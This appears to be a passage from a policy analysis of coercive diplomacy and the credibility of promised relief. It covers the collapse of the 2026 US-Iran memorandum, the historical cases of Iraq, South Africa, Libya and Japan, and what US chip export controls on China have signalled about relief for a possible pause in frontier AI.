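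On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war, and their strikes that day killed Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas passes in peacetime. A ceasefire took hold on 8 April, and in mid-April the United States imposed a naval blockade on Iranian ports.

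The two governments then negotiated a memorandum of understanding, for which news reports give three different dates. Arab News gave 14 June, roughly when the parties announced that the text was final. They had planned to sign at a ceremony in Switzerland on 19 June but decided to sign digitally and sooner. Trump signed on Wednesday 17 June, a White House official told Reuters (*The Jerusalem Post*, *White House: US President Donald Trump signs MoU with Iran*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry announced the signing early on Thursday 18 June, Tehran time, and Iranian and Chinese accounts use that date.

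The ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that having both presidents sign would raise "the costs of violating it", according to China Daily's *Iranian, US presidents sign peace MoU digitally* (2026). In their model, Kydd and McManus assume something similar about public promises.

Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) transcribes the fourteen points as an American official read them to reporters. Iran would get some relief at once, and the two sides would take up to 60 days to negotiate a final deal on its nuclear programme and the end of sanctions. The United States would also help organise at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction, which in Pauly's terms is a carrot and not an assurance. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that American officials stressed they would waive sanctions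 but not permanently end them. Sanctions would end permanently only on a schedule in the final deal.

| Commitment in the memorandum | What happened |
|---|---|
| The US removes its blockade within 30 days | It lifted the blockade a day after the signing and reimposed it on 15 July |
| The US waives sanctions on Iranian oil until it ends them | It issued a 60-day licence on 22 June and revoked it on 7 July |
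| The US makes Iran's frozen funds available | Iran's president announced on 29 June that $6 billion would be released |
| Iran uses its "best efforts" to give merchant ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days | Attacks on ships resumed within two weeks |
| Both sides reach a final deal within 60 days | The period ended on 17 August without one |

The oil licence was valuable while it lasted. It let Iran sell oil openly for the first time since 2018 and take payment in dollars for the first time since 2007 (ABC News, *What to know about Treasury Department's temporary license for Iranian oil sales*, 2026). But it fell short of the commitment from the start. The United States had undertaken to waive the sanctions until it ended them, whereas the licence would expire on 21 August (World Oil, *U.S. eases Iran oil sanctions under temporary peace agreement*, 2026). The Treasury had issued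 no guidance by the day after it published the licence, and ABC News found that many firms preferred not to take the risk. Banks had reacted similarly in 2016.

It is also unclear whether Iran ever received the frozen money. According to Xinhua's *Iran's president says 6-bln-USD frozen funds in Qatar to be released* (2026), President Masoud Pezeshkian said that $6 billion of the $12 billion in Qatar would be released and that his government was working to recover the rest.

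The agreement broke down over shipping. Iran wanted to control traffic through the strait, but ships had begun using a route near Oman overseen by the American military. Iran had attacked two vessels there by the end of June (Naharnet, *Iran president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released*, 2026). On 7 July projectiles hit three tankers. The Treasury revoked the oil licence within hours, and an American official said Iran's behaviour in the strait had to have consequences (Associated Press, *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil*, 2026). Buyers had until 17 July to complete existing deals (Sputnik, *US Revokes Iran Oil License*, 2026). By the time the United States reimposed its blockade on 15 July, both sides were attacking again and the nuclear talks had stalled (Gambrell, *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships*, 2026).

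In 2018 the United States withdrew sanctions relief while Iran was keeping its side of the deal. In 2026 it withdrew relief after attacks on ships whose safe passage Iran had promised to arrange, which is closer to the conditional punishment that coercion requires. The second withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence that American promises cannot be trusted. Iran could still claim that Washington had broken its word first, since the memorandum left the future administration of the strait to talks between Iran, Oman and their neighbours. A dispute over something else had again deprived Iran of the relief that was supposed to lead to a nuclear settlement.

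### Iran asks for relief first

Talks through Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough around the start of November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal*. On 9 November Baghaei said that the sanctions, the blockade and the war on all fronts had to end before talks could resume. Under Iran's latest offer, talks could then restart in as few as two days instead of seven, as EconoTimes' *Iran Demands End to Sanctions, Blockade and Fighting Before U.S. Talks* (2026) reported.

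Washington wanted Iran to reopen the strait and make nuclear concessions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called some of Iran's demands "outrageous and ridiculous" but did not specify which (Inquisitr, *Iran's Esmaeil Baghaei says talks require end to sanctions and fighting*, 2026).

The June memorandum had already put some relief before talks. Both sides agreed to start negotiating only once the fighting had stopped and the United States had begun to lift the blockade, waive the oil sanctions and release the frozen funds. They also made the talks conditional on "continuing implementation" of these measures. If Baghaei meant all American sanctions, his demand went further, because the memorandum left most of those for the final deal.

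Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, sounded more flexible in early December. On December 5 he called the memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations and said Iran's demands were the ones it contained, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In an interview that Iranian media quoted the next day, he said Iran did not trust the United States, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). He said Washington could earn that trust by meeting seven Iranian demands, or by taking confidence-building steps that would allow technical talks about them.

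A government that has twice lost promised relief might well ask to receive it in advance, but that is only one possible reason for Iran's terms. American and Israeli forces have attacked the country twice and killed its supreme leader, and Iran has learned how much it can hurt its opponents by closing the strait. Any of these could have hardened its position, and the sequence of events is not enough to tell which did.

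The closure also makes Washington a target that needs assurance. If it lifts the blockade first, it has to trust Iran to reopen the strait and keep it open. A commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said on 5 December that the strait remained closed and that traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 vessels a month before the war to five or six a day. The American blockade was also still in place.

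## Iraq, Libya, South Africa and Japan: other targets that judged whether compliance would pay

Iran at least received some sanctions relief before losing it. Iraq gave up its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War and was still under sanctions when American forces invaded twelve years later. Its leaders, like those of South Africa and Japan, came to think that complying would gain them little and chose defiance. Libya's leader had similar fears in 2003 but complied anyway, and for eight years he got most of what Britain and the United States had promised.

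| Case | Demand | Relief on offer | What leaders believed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Give up banned weapons and admit inspectors | An end to the ban on buying Iraqi oil | At first that sanctions would end soon, later that they would stay regardless | Iraq disarmed in secret, then stopped cooperating with inspectors |
| South Africa, 1977–88 | Join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and open all nuclear sites | Nuclear fuel and trade, while other sanctions depended on ending apartheid | Joining would bring little relief | It built six bombs |
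| Libya, 2003 | Give up nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | An end to US sanctions | The offer might be a trap | It gave up the programmes |
| Japan, 1941 | Withdraw from China and Indochina | Release of frozen funds and a trade agreement | Oil was running out and the price of more was too high | It went to war |

### Iraq: sanctions with or without inspectors

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and kept them after an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. The sanctions hurt because Iraq had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals, according to Pauly. In Resolution 687, of April 1991, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new inspection body, UNSCOM, would check Iraq's compliance with the help of the IAEA.

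The Council also stated terms for lifting the sanctions. Once it agreed that Iraq had met the weapons demands, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would have "no further force or effect". It tied a separate ban on selling goods to Iraq to a longer list of obligations. On paper, this was close to Pauly's recommendation to tie different punishments to different demands. But relief required the Council's agreement, so the United States or Britain could veto it.

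Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, first tried to comply without admitting what weapons Iraq had. In 1991 he ordered his officials to destroy weapons in secret. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, told the scientist drafting Iraq's nuclear declaration to include only what outsiders already knew. The Iraq Survey Group, which looked for the weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that Saddam had expected the sanctions to last three years at most. Recordings of his meetings, captured by American forces, show him already complaining in August 1991 that he had handed over everything and received "not even a piece of bread". He had not handed over everything, since Iraq did not admit to a biological weapons programme until July 1995.

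Because Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret and had not documented the destruction, inspectors could not confirm that the weapons were gone. One of Saddam's advisers, Amir al-Sa'adi, later told the Survey Group that this mistake had done Iraq as much harm as invading Kuwait. When Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraqi officials hurried to disclose whatever he might reveal. They packed documents into a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. Western governments took the episode as proof that Iraq confessed only when caught, but the CIA concluded in 2004 that it had been a genuine attempt to come clean.

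Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, hoping this would end the sanctions, but they stayed in place. France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, gave Saddam Hussein public grounds for doubting that compliance would end sanctions. In *Policy Speech on Iraq* (1997), she rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions, and that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful". Iraq's ambassador to the UN objected the next day, in the Government of Iraq's *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997), that this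 contradicted Resolution 687, and he was right about the ban on buying Iraqi oil.

In February 1998 Iraq accepted a new inspection agreement. Washington said it would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq kept to the agreement, partly because Iraq had not accounted for 600 missing Kuwaitis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*. In August Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with inspectors. Congress made removing Saddam's government official American policy in October, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December. By then Saddam could expect sanctions whether he complied or not, so *q* had risen to equal *p* in the formula for complying.

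American distrust of Iraq had some basis. Several officials close to Saddam told the Iraq Survey Group that they expected him to restart weapons work once sanctions ended, and he had ordered state companies to keep their nuclear scientists. The group found no written plan to restart the work. Charles Duelfer (2010), a former deputy head of UNSCOM who later led the Survey Group, writes that Iraq tested the inspectors from the start and that the Security Council responded weakly. Lifting sanctions would have given Saddam money to rebuild what he had destroyed.

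Iraq also sometimes gave way to threats alone. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to force the Council to lift sanctions. He pulled them back when the United States sent forces, and Iraq then recognised its border with Kuwait. Albright attributed this to American firmness. In November 2002, with an invasion looming, he let inspectors return although nobody had made him a credible promise. Pauly concedes that his theory fails in that case.

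In 1994 the United States could reward Iraq's retreat simply by not attacking. In 2003 it invaded after a final demand that Saddam leave the country. Cebul and colleagues cite Robert Jervis's criticism that Washington had refused to promise Saddam could stay in power if he disarmed. They also mention evidence that he expected other powers to restrain the United States. If so, he may have doubted that it would invade, as well as that it would leave him in power if he complied.

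### South Africa: one punishment for two offences

South Africa's white-minority government faced an early form of technology denial. From 1975 the United States withheld fuel for the country's Safari-1 research reactor and refused to refund what South Africa had already paid. The United States wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and open all its nuclear sites to inspectors.

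In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that its satellites had found a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American diplomats confronted the South Africans with photographs and threatened serious consequences, and France threatened to withhold fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station. South Africa called off the test, which would not have involved a nuclear explosion, and promised it had no plans for nuclear weapons. Eight months later the defence minister approved plans to produce them.

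South Africa's leaders had decided that restraint would gain them little. Their embassy in Washington reported that American policy towards white-ruled southern Africa had gathered momentum and would be hard to slow. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company, recalled thinking that if he had to take the punishment, "I at least want to be guilty".

The two grievances became harder to separate in the 1980s. In 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto, and the act's measures against apartheid included a ban on nuclear trade. Joining the treaty would have reopened that trade. But the five conditions Pauly lists for lifting the act's sanctions all concerned apartheid, and they included the release of political prisoners and talks on democratic government. That same year, an American envoy told the foreign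 minister that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform.

By September 1985, South Africa was under severe pressure. Lenders had called in loans, and Pauly cites an estimate that financial sanctions alone cost the country $15–27 billion. That month, ministers reviewed the weapons programme with this pressure in mind and kept it, but limited it to seven bombs.

South Africa probably would not have given up its bombs easily if it had faced only nuclear sanctions. Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in neighbouring Angola, and South African officials deliberately dragged out their talks with the IAEA. In 1981 Reagan privately signalled that he would not press for majority rule, but he also relaxed the nuclear demand and settled for a promise to consult before any test. Nobody ever offered South Africa substantial economic relief just for joining the Non-Proliferation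 Treaty.

Such an offer would have meant helping the apartheid economy in return for nuclear restraint, and Congress had good reason to refuse. A coalition might face a similar choice if the state it wanted to pause was also persecuting a minority or threatening a neighbour.

President F. W. de Klerk had South Africa's nuclear bombs dismantled after he took office in 1989. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the 1986 sanctions the same day. Pauly does not claim this as a success for coercion, because the Soviet threat had faded and the outgoing government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority one.

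### Libya: a promise that lasted eight years

Britain and the United States separated their demands on Libya. They blamed Libyan agents for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and also wanted Libya to abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In August 1998 they offered an end to UN sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects for trial. American sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with the weapons. Libya handed the men over in April 1999, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, therefore saw one concession rewarded before he had to consider the next.

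Qaddafi kept buying nuclear equipment anyway. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, his officials paid the smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a complete enrichment plant. In early 2003, as American forces gathered around Iraq, his son Seif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to clear the air about its weapons.

Qaddafi feared that a confession would give the Americans an excuse to attack. "They implicated Saddam Hussein and they want to implicate us too," he told his foreign minister. British and American negotiators spent most of the year trying to ease this fear. They kept the talks secret from Israel and from hawkish officials such as John Bolton, who might have wrecked them. In October the British and Americans seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. Instead of announcing the seizure as proof of Libyan deceit, they took the evidence quietly to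 Libya's intelligence chief, and Libya admitted a team of experts within two weeks.

The experts found the Libyans still evasive about their nuclear work. In November a CIA officer gave the Libyans a recording of their nuclear chief discussing enrichment with Khan, along with a personal message from President George W. Bush. During the experts' second visit, in December, Libya handed over designs for a nuclear warhead. American soldiers then captured Saddam, and the Libyans asked to postpone their announcement. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, spent half an hour on the phone reassuring Qaddafi. Libya renounced its programmes on 19 December.

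Relief followed fairly quickly. Washington lifted most of its trade sanctions on Libya in 2004, restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and removed the country from its list of terrorism sponsors that June.

Vice-President Dick Cheney credited the Iraq war with Libya's change of course, and the war surely added to the pressure. Pauly replies that Libya kept importing nuclear equipment for months after the invasion, and that Saddam's capture made Qaddafi hesitate when it should have hurried him. This is good evidence that fear alone was not enough, but it does not show that the reassurance would have worked without the fear. By December 2003 both were at full strength, and sanctions had helped to halve Libya's oil output since the 1970s.

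In March 2011, American, British and allied aircraft intervened in Libya as Qaddafi's forces advanced on rebel cities, and by October he was dead. Britain had pledged in writing in 2006 not to use force against Libya. The intervention was a response to his treatment of Libyan civilians and was unrelated to weapons, so its defenders can say that nobody punished him for disarming. Pauly nevertheless counts it as a broken assurance, and another ruler deciding whether to disarm would have noticed that Qaddafi was overthrown after disarming. In the memoirs Pauly consulted, none of the senior officials who debated the intervention with President Obama mentioned the 2003 disarmament bargain. A few junior staff warned that countries such as Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons.

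Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to attack. In 2018 Bolton, by then national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea, and North Korea threatened to call off a summit. But North Korea had tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and Libya may have been a convenient justification for a decision it had already made. Iran still signed the JCPOA four years after Qaddafi's death. The intervention clearly gave later targets a strong argument against disarming, but it is much harder to find a country that would have disarmed if the intervention had not happened.

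### Japan: oil, time and a price too high

Japan in 1941 most resembles a country facing chip denial, because its opponents controlled an input it could not replace. It bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and when it moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze its funds in America. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* says he wanted to keep the Japanese guessing, with a noose around their neck and an occasional jerk. The historian Jonathan Utley has argued that officials then turned this flexible restriction into a full embargo by refusing to release any of the frozen money for oil. Officials could do the same to chip controls by refusing every licence by default.

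Britain and the Dutch authorities in the East Indies cut off supplies too. At the end of July Japan's navy chief, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the country's fuel stocks would last two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. Every month of negotiation therefore left the navy with less fuel. On 6 September Japan's leaders resolved to prepare for war while continuing to negotiate.

Japan offered concessions on 28 August, including wording on non-aggression similar to what the Americans had requested. Roosevelt responded with two more conditions. The Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburō Nomura, made further concessions, and the Americans again refused. The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks Roosevelt understood that the extra conditions would prevent a deal. On 26 November, after another round of talks, Secretary of State Cordell Hull gave Nomura a ten-point note calling on Japan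 to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina.

Pauly presents the note as ten additional demands and the outbreak of war as a failure of assurance. In his reading, the embargo no longer seemed to depend on what Japan did. But in the note the United States also offered, among other things, to release the frozen funds and negotiate a trade agreement. Relief was available, but on terms Japan's leaders would not accept. Hideki Tojo, the general who became prime minister in October, had argued that leaving China would throw away everything Japan had gained there. The value of what Japan had to give up (*v* in the formula) was at least as great an obstacle as doubt about the promise of relief, although repeatedly adding conditions also encourages that doubt.

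Japanese leaders knew that the United States was far stronger. The political scientist Scott Sagan writes that they compared war to a desperate operation on a patient who would otherwise die.

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have prevented the war. Paul Schroeder argued in 1958 that Washington could have reached a settlement if it had sought only to halt Japan's southward advance and loosen Japan's alliance with Germany, and that American insistence on liberating China made war unavoidable. Herbert Feis doubted in 1950 that even a meeting between Roosevelt and Japan's prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, could have succeeded, because the Japanese army's terms left Konoe so little room to compromise.

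Before sending his note, Hull had considered a smaller bargain, a three-month truce under which Japan would leave southern Indochina and the United States would sell it some oil for civilian use. He dropped the idea after China's government protested strongly and Churchill worried about Chinese morale. The truce would probably have delayed the war. It might even have prevented it, since by early 1942 the German army was retreating from Moscow and going to war would have looked like a worse gamble for Japan. But the dispute over China would still have been unresolved when the truce expired.

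The parallel with chips has limits. Ships use up oil, but a data centre can run the same chips for years, so a state cut off from new ones has no date when everything stops. Japan could also hope to seize and pump the oil wells in the Dutch East Indies, while a state that captured Taiwan's chip factories would still need foreign machines, parts and engineers to run them. Both differences make a desperate attack less likely, though a government might still feel it faced a deadline if it expected a rival to build a decisive AI system within a year or two.

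### The choice of cases

Most of this evidence comes from one scholar, Pauly, who is arguing for a theory. He counts at least 21 occasions when states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He studied four countries, partly because there are good records of their leaders' thinking, and the United States was a leading coercer in all four cases. He discusses Japan only briefly, as an illustration in his conclusion, and does not test rival explanations for it as he does for the four countries.

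He also rated the credibility of each threat and promise himself, knowing how each episode had ended. The ratings for Iraq are the most trustworthy, because they draw on private recordings. Those for Libya rely heavily on accounts from British and American officials who were proud of their diplomacy.

Across his chapters on the four countries, Pauly rates 12 episodes as combining a credible and severe threat with a weak promise, and the target defied the threat in ten. He attributes two of these refusals, both by Libya before 1998, to an American demand for regime change that no ruler would accept. The two concessions were Iraq's in 2002 and Iran's in 2003, when American armies were in a neighboring country or on their way. Those two cases better fit a theory that compliance depends on the severity of the threat.

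Pauly's ratings include no case of a mild threat paired with a highly believable promise, so they cannot show how much pressure a coalition could do without. The closest case is South Africa in 1977, where he rates the threatened punishment as low and the promise as moderately believable. Pretoria cancelled its nuclear test but went on to build the bombs.

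## What US chip controls since 2022 have signalled about relief

No government has asked China to pause frontier AI in return for chips, but Chinese officials have had four years to see what makes Washington tighten or ease its controls. They and other states would judge a later promise of relief partly by that record.

| Date | Step | Stated aim | What China could do to get relief |
|---|---|---|---|
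| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment | Keep advanced computing from China's military and security services | Nothing specified |
| Late 2023 | Controls on more chips, and on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Close gaps in the 2022 rules | Nothing specified |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Slow China's production of advanced chips | Nothing specified |
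| January 2025 | Worldwide limits on chip exports (the AI Diffusion Rule) | Keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and allied countries | Nothing, although many other countries could negotiate |
| April 2025 | Ban on Nvidia's H20 | Officials later called it a bargaining chip | Nothing specified at the time |
| January 2026 | Opening to Nvidia's H200 | Allow sales to approved customers under security conditions | Buyers had to show adequate security |
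| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Stop companies getting round the earlier rules | Nothing specified |

### A lead with no end point

Three weeks before the first chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (Sullivan, 2022). He added that the restrictions on Russia had shown that export controls could also impose costs on an adversary.

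A target can comply with a specific demand, but it has no way to satisfy a rival that wants to stay ahead. Every Chinese advance shortens the US lead and gives Washington a reason to tighten the controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave more specific reasons for the October 2022 rules, naming weapons of mass destruction, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The bureau could have turned these concerns into conditions for relief, such as guarantees about who would use the chips, but the announcement offered none. Licence applications for advanced factories faced a presumption of denial if the factory was Chinese-owned and a case-by-case review if a multinational owned it, so a Chinese owner could do nothing to qualify for the more lenient review.

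The announcement did contain one punishment that China could end by cooperating. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign organisations that it has been unable to check. If a government blocked an inspection for 60 days, BIS would put the company on that list, and after 60 more days it could move the company to the much harsher Entity List. Companies that met the requirements could come off the Unverified List, and BIS removed nine organisations that day while adding 31. These terms applied to individual companies and did not affect the chip ban. Still, they show that American officials know how to write a rule that rewards a government for admitting inspectors, and a pause would need such a rule.

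The controls grew over the next two years. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups. Close allies could buy almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries, including China, remained barred from buying. Each country in the middle group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, and could double that by signing an agreement with Washington. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes this as a way to use chips as leverage over undecided countries, and points out that the rule set out no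 path from the middle group to the top one.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, days before most of it was due to take effect. The rule had set out what a government could do to get more chips, but the offer lasted four months and China would have gained nothing from it.

### The H20: banned in April, released in July

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US tightened its chip controls in 2023. The chip is poorly suited to training large models but good at running them. On 9 April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Washington raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% the same day, and China had put seven rare earths under export control shortly before. In July Nvidia said it had been assured that it would get the licences.

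Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, from that month, reports that officials explained the reversal by saying, for the first time, that the ban had been a bargaining chip all along. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the US was releasing the H20 in return for rare-earth magnets. Only weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

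Rhodium Group separates "foundational" controls, meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking permanently, from "transactional" ones, which Washington imposes to trade away. This distinction would have been little help to a Chinese official reading the April letter, because nobody had publicly assigned the H20 ban to either category. Senior members of the administration disagreed about which it was even after lifting it.

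Lutnick also gave a commercial reason, which was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology so that Huawei would have fewer customers. On this reasoning, Washington should let Nvidia sell China better chips as Huawei's improve, a return to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. Rhodium Group points out that if better Chinese chips lead Washington to relax its controls, Beijing has one more reason to fund them.

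China seems to have won relief by withholding minerals and by building an alternative to Nvidia, both of which a pause coalition would want to discourage. In the formula for complying, each lowers *p*, the chance that denial continues if the target refuses. The 2025 evidence comes from only one episode, and Nvidia's lobbying clearly mattered too, but nothing in it would suggest to Beijing that restraint in AI brings access to chips.

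BIS has also granted temporary relief. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Companies can place some orders within a year, but that is too little time to plan a data centre around.

### The H200 and the relief that Beijing held back

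Trump went further in December 2025, saying that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, but it is far more capable than the H20 and can train advanced models. BIS formalized the change in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced near-automatic refusal with individual review.

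The conditions listed in the Federal Register (2026) mostly protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that sales to China will not use up factory capacity that American customers need. The recipient must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. None of the conditions limits which models a buyer may train. Washington also charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States on their way to China, which gave it a financial reason to let the sales continue.

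According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which cites Reuters, China agreed in January to import several hundred thousand H200 chips. By mid-May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none. The Chinese government had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, which also cites Reuters.

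American officials were not holding up H200 sales to China at this stage. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July he told Congress that the quantity shipped was still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

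In August Beijing began to admit some H200s case by case but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. It gave no reason. The stockpile figure comes from unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, since 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be an implausibly low $4,000 each. Most of the chips must have been sold in another quarter or not yet counted as sales.

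The Chinese government complains constantly about chip controls, but it had reasons to turn chips away. Rhodium Group, which had expected something like this, argued in 2025 that China's leaders would not leave the country's security and economy dependent on their main adversary, and that Chinese companies had learned from three years of controls to prepare for the next crackdown. Talk of addiction must have strengthened that view. Beijing already had the means to act on it, including energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred the H20 from new data centres. Keeping Nvidia out also guaranteed customers for Huawei.

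The episode suggests that a coalition could overestimate the value of its main inducement. Chinese companies badly wanted the H200, but the government would decide whether to pause, and it valued the chips less than they did. The government saw both a benefit and a risk in relief that Washington could withdraw. Hawaii's sugar planters learned about that risk too late, and Iran's central bank acted on it by refusing to move scarce money into a European payment channel.

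But the United States asked the Chinese government for nothing in exchange for the H200, so Beijing gave up no agreement by turning the chips away. The H200 was also an old model, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned. China might respond differently to an offer of current chips with some protection against a new ban. Beijing also let some H200s in and left hundreds of thousands just across the border, so it could still change its mind.

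### New limits between summits

AI was on the agenda when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments were reportedly considering a regular dialogue on AI safety. About two weeks later, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated. The guidance only settled a doubt that the retreat from the Diffusion Rule had created, but a Chinese official might have taken it for a new restriction.

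The November 2026 rule was plainly new. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries, which the controls on shipments did not clearly prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

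According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires sellers to get a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and it formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule.

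This US rule could restrict some of the H200s that Beijing had told Chinese companies to keep abroad, unless the chips' existing licences already cover such use.

The rule appeared days before another summit between Trump and Xi (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from an "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The ministry did not specify what the consensus covered, so the accusation is hard to assess, and an American official could answer that closing a loophole breaks no promise. Either way, the leaders' talks had not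 prevented a further round of controls on China.

Congress could make relief harder still by writing chip restrictions into law. BIS can withdraw its own rules, but a president who wants to reward a pause by lifting a statutory restriction may need a temporary waiver or a vote that he cannot win, as Obama did with Iran. Rhodium Group described two bills in 2025 that would add restrictions by law. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the chip controls to computing power that companies rent through foreign cloud services, and the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers verify that each chip stays at its authorised location.

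The United States has broken few promises to China over chips. It released the H20 after saying it would, and it did license the H200. But it has never promised China chips in return for a particular change in China's AI development. A coalition that made such a promise would have to explain why the United States, after years of pursuing the largest possible lead, now wanted something else.

### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

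Some American experts think Washington should not offer China relief. Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI in Biden's National Security Council, made this case before the May summit in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He says China is eight months behind the United States and thinks it can close the gap. In his view, Beijing therefore has no interest in limits that would stop it from catching up, and it uses talks on AI safety to ask for technology. When the two governments held such talks in 2024, he writes, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

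McGuire sees three ways to change China's attitude. Washington could loosen the controls and hope that China keeps its word, or wait for a disaster that frightens both sides, as the Cuban missile crisis did. He prefers the third, a campaign of "maximum pressure" in which the United States would cut off legal purchases, rented computing, smuggling and the supply of chipmaking technology. He thinks this could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, because China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. Any dialogue would cover only safety, not export controls.

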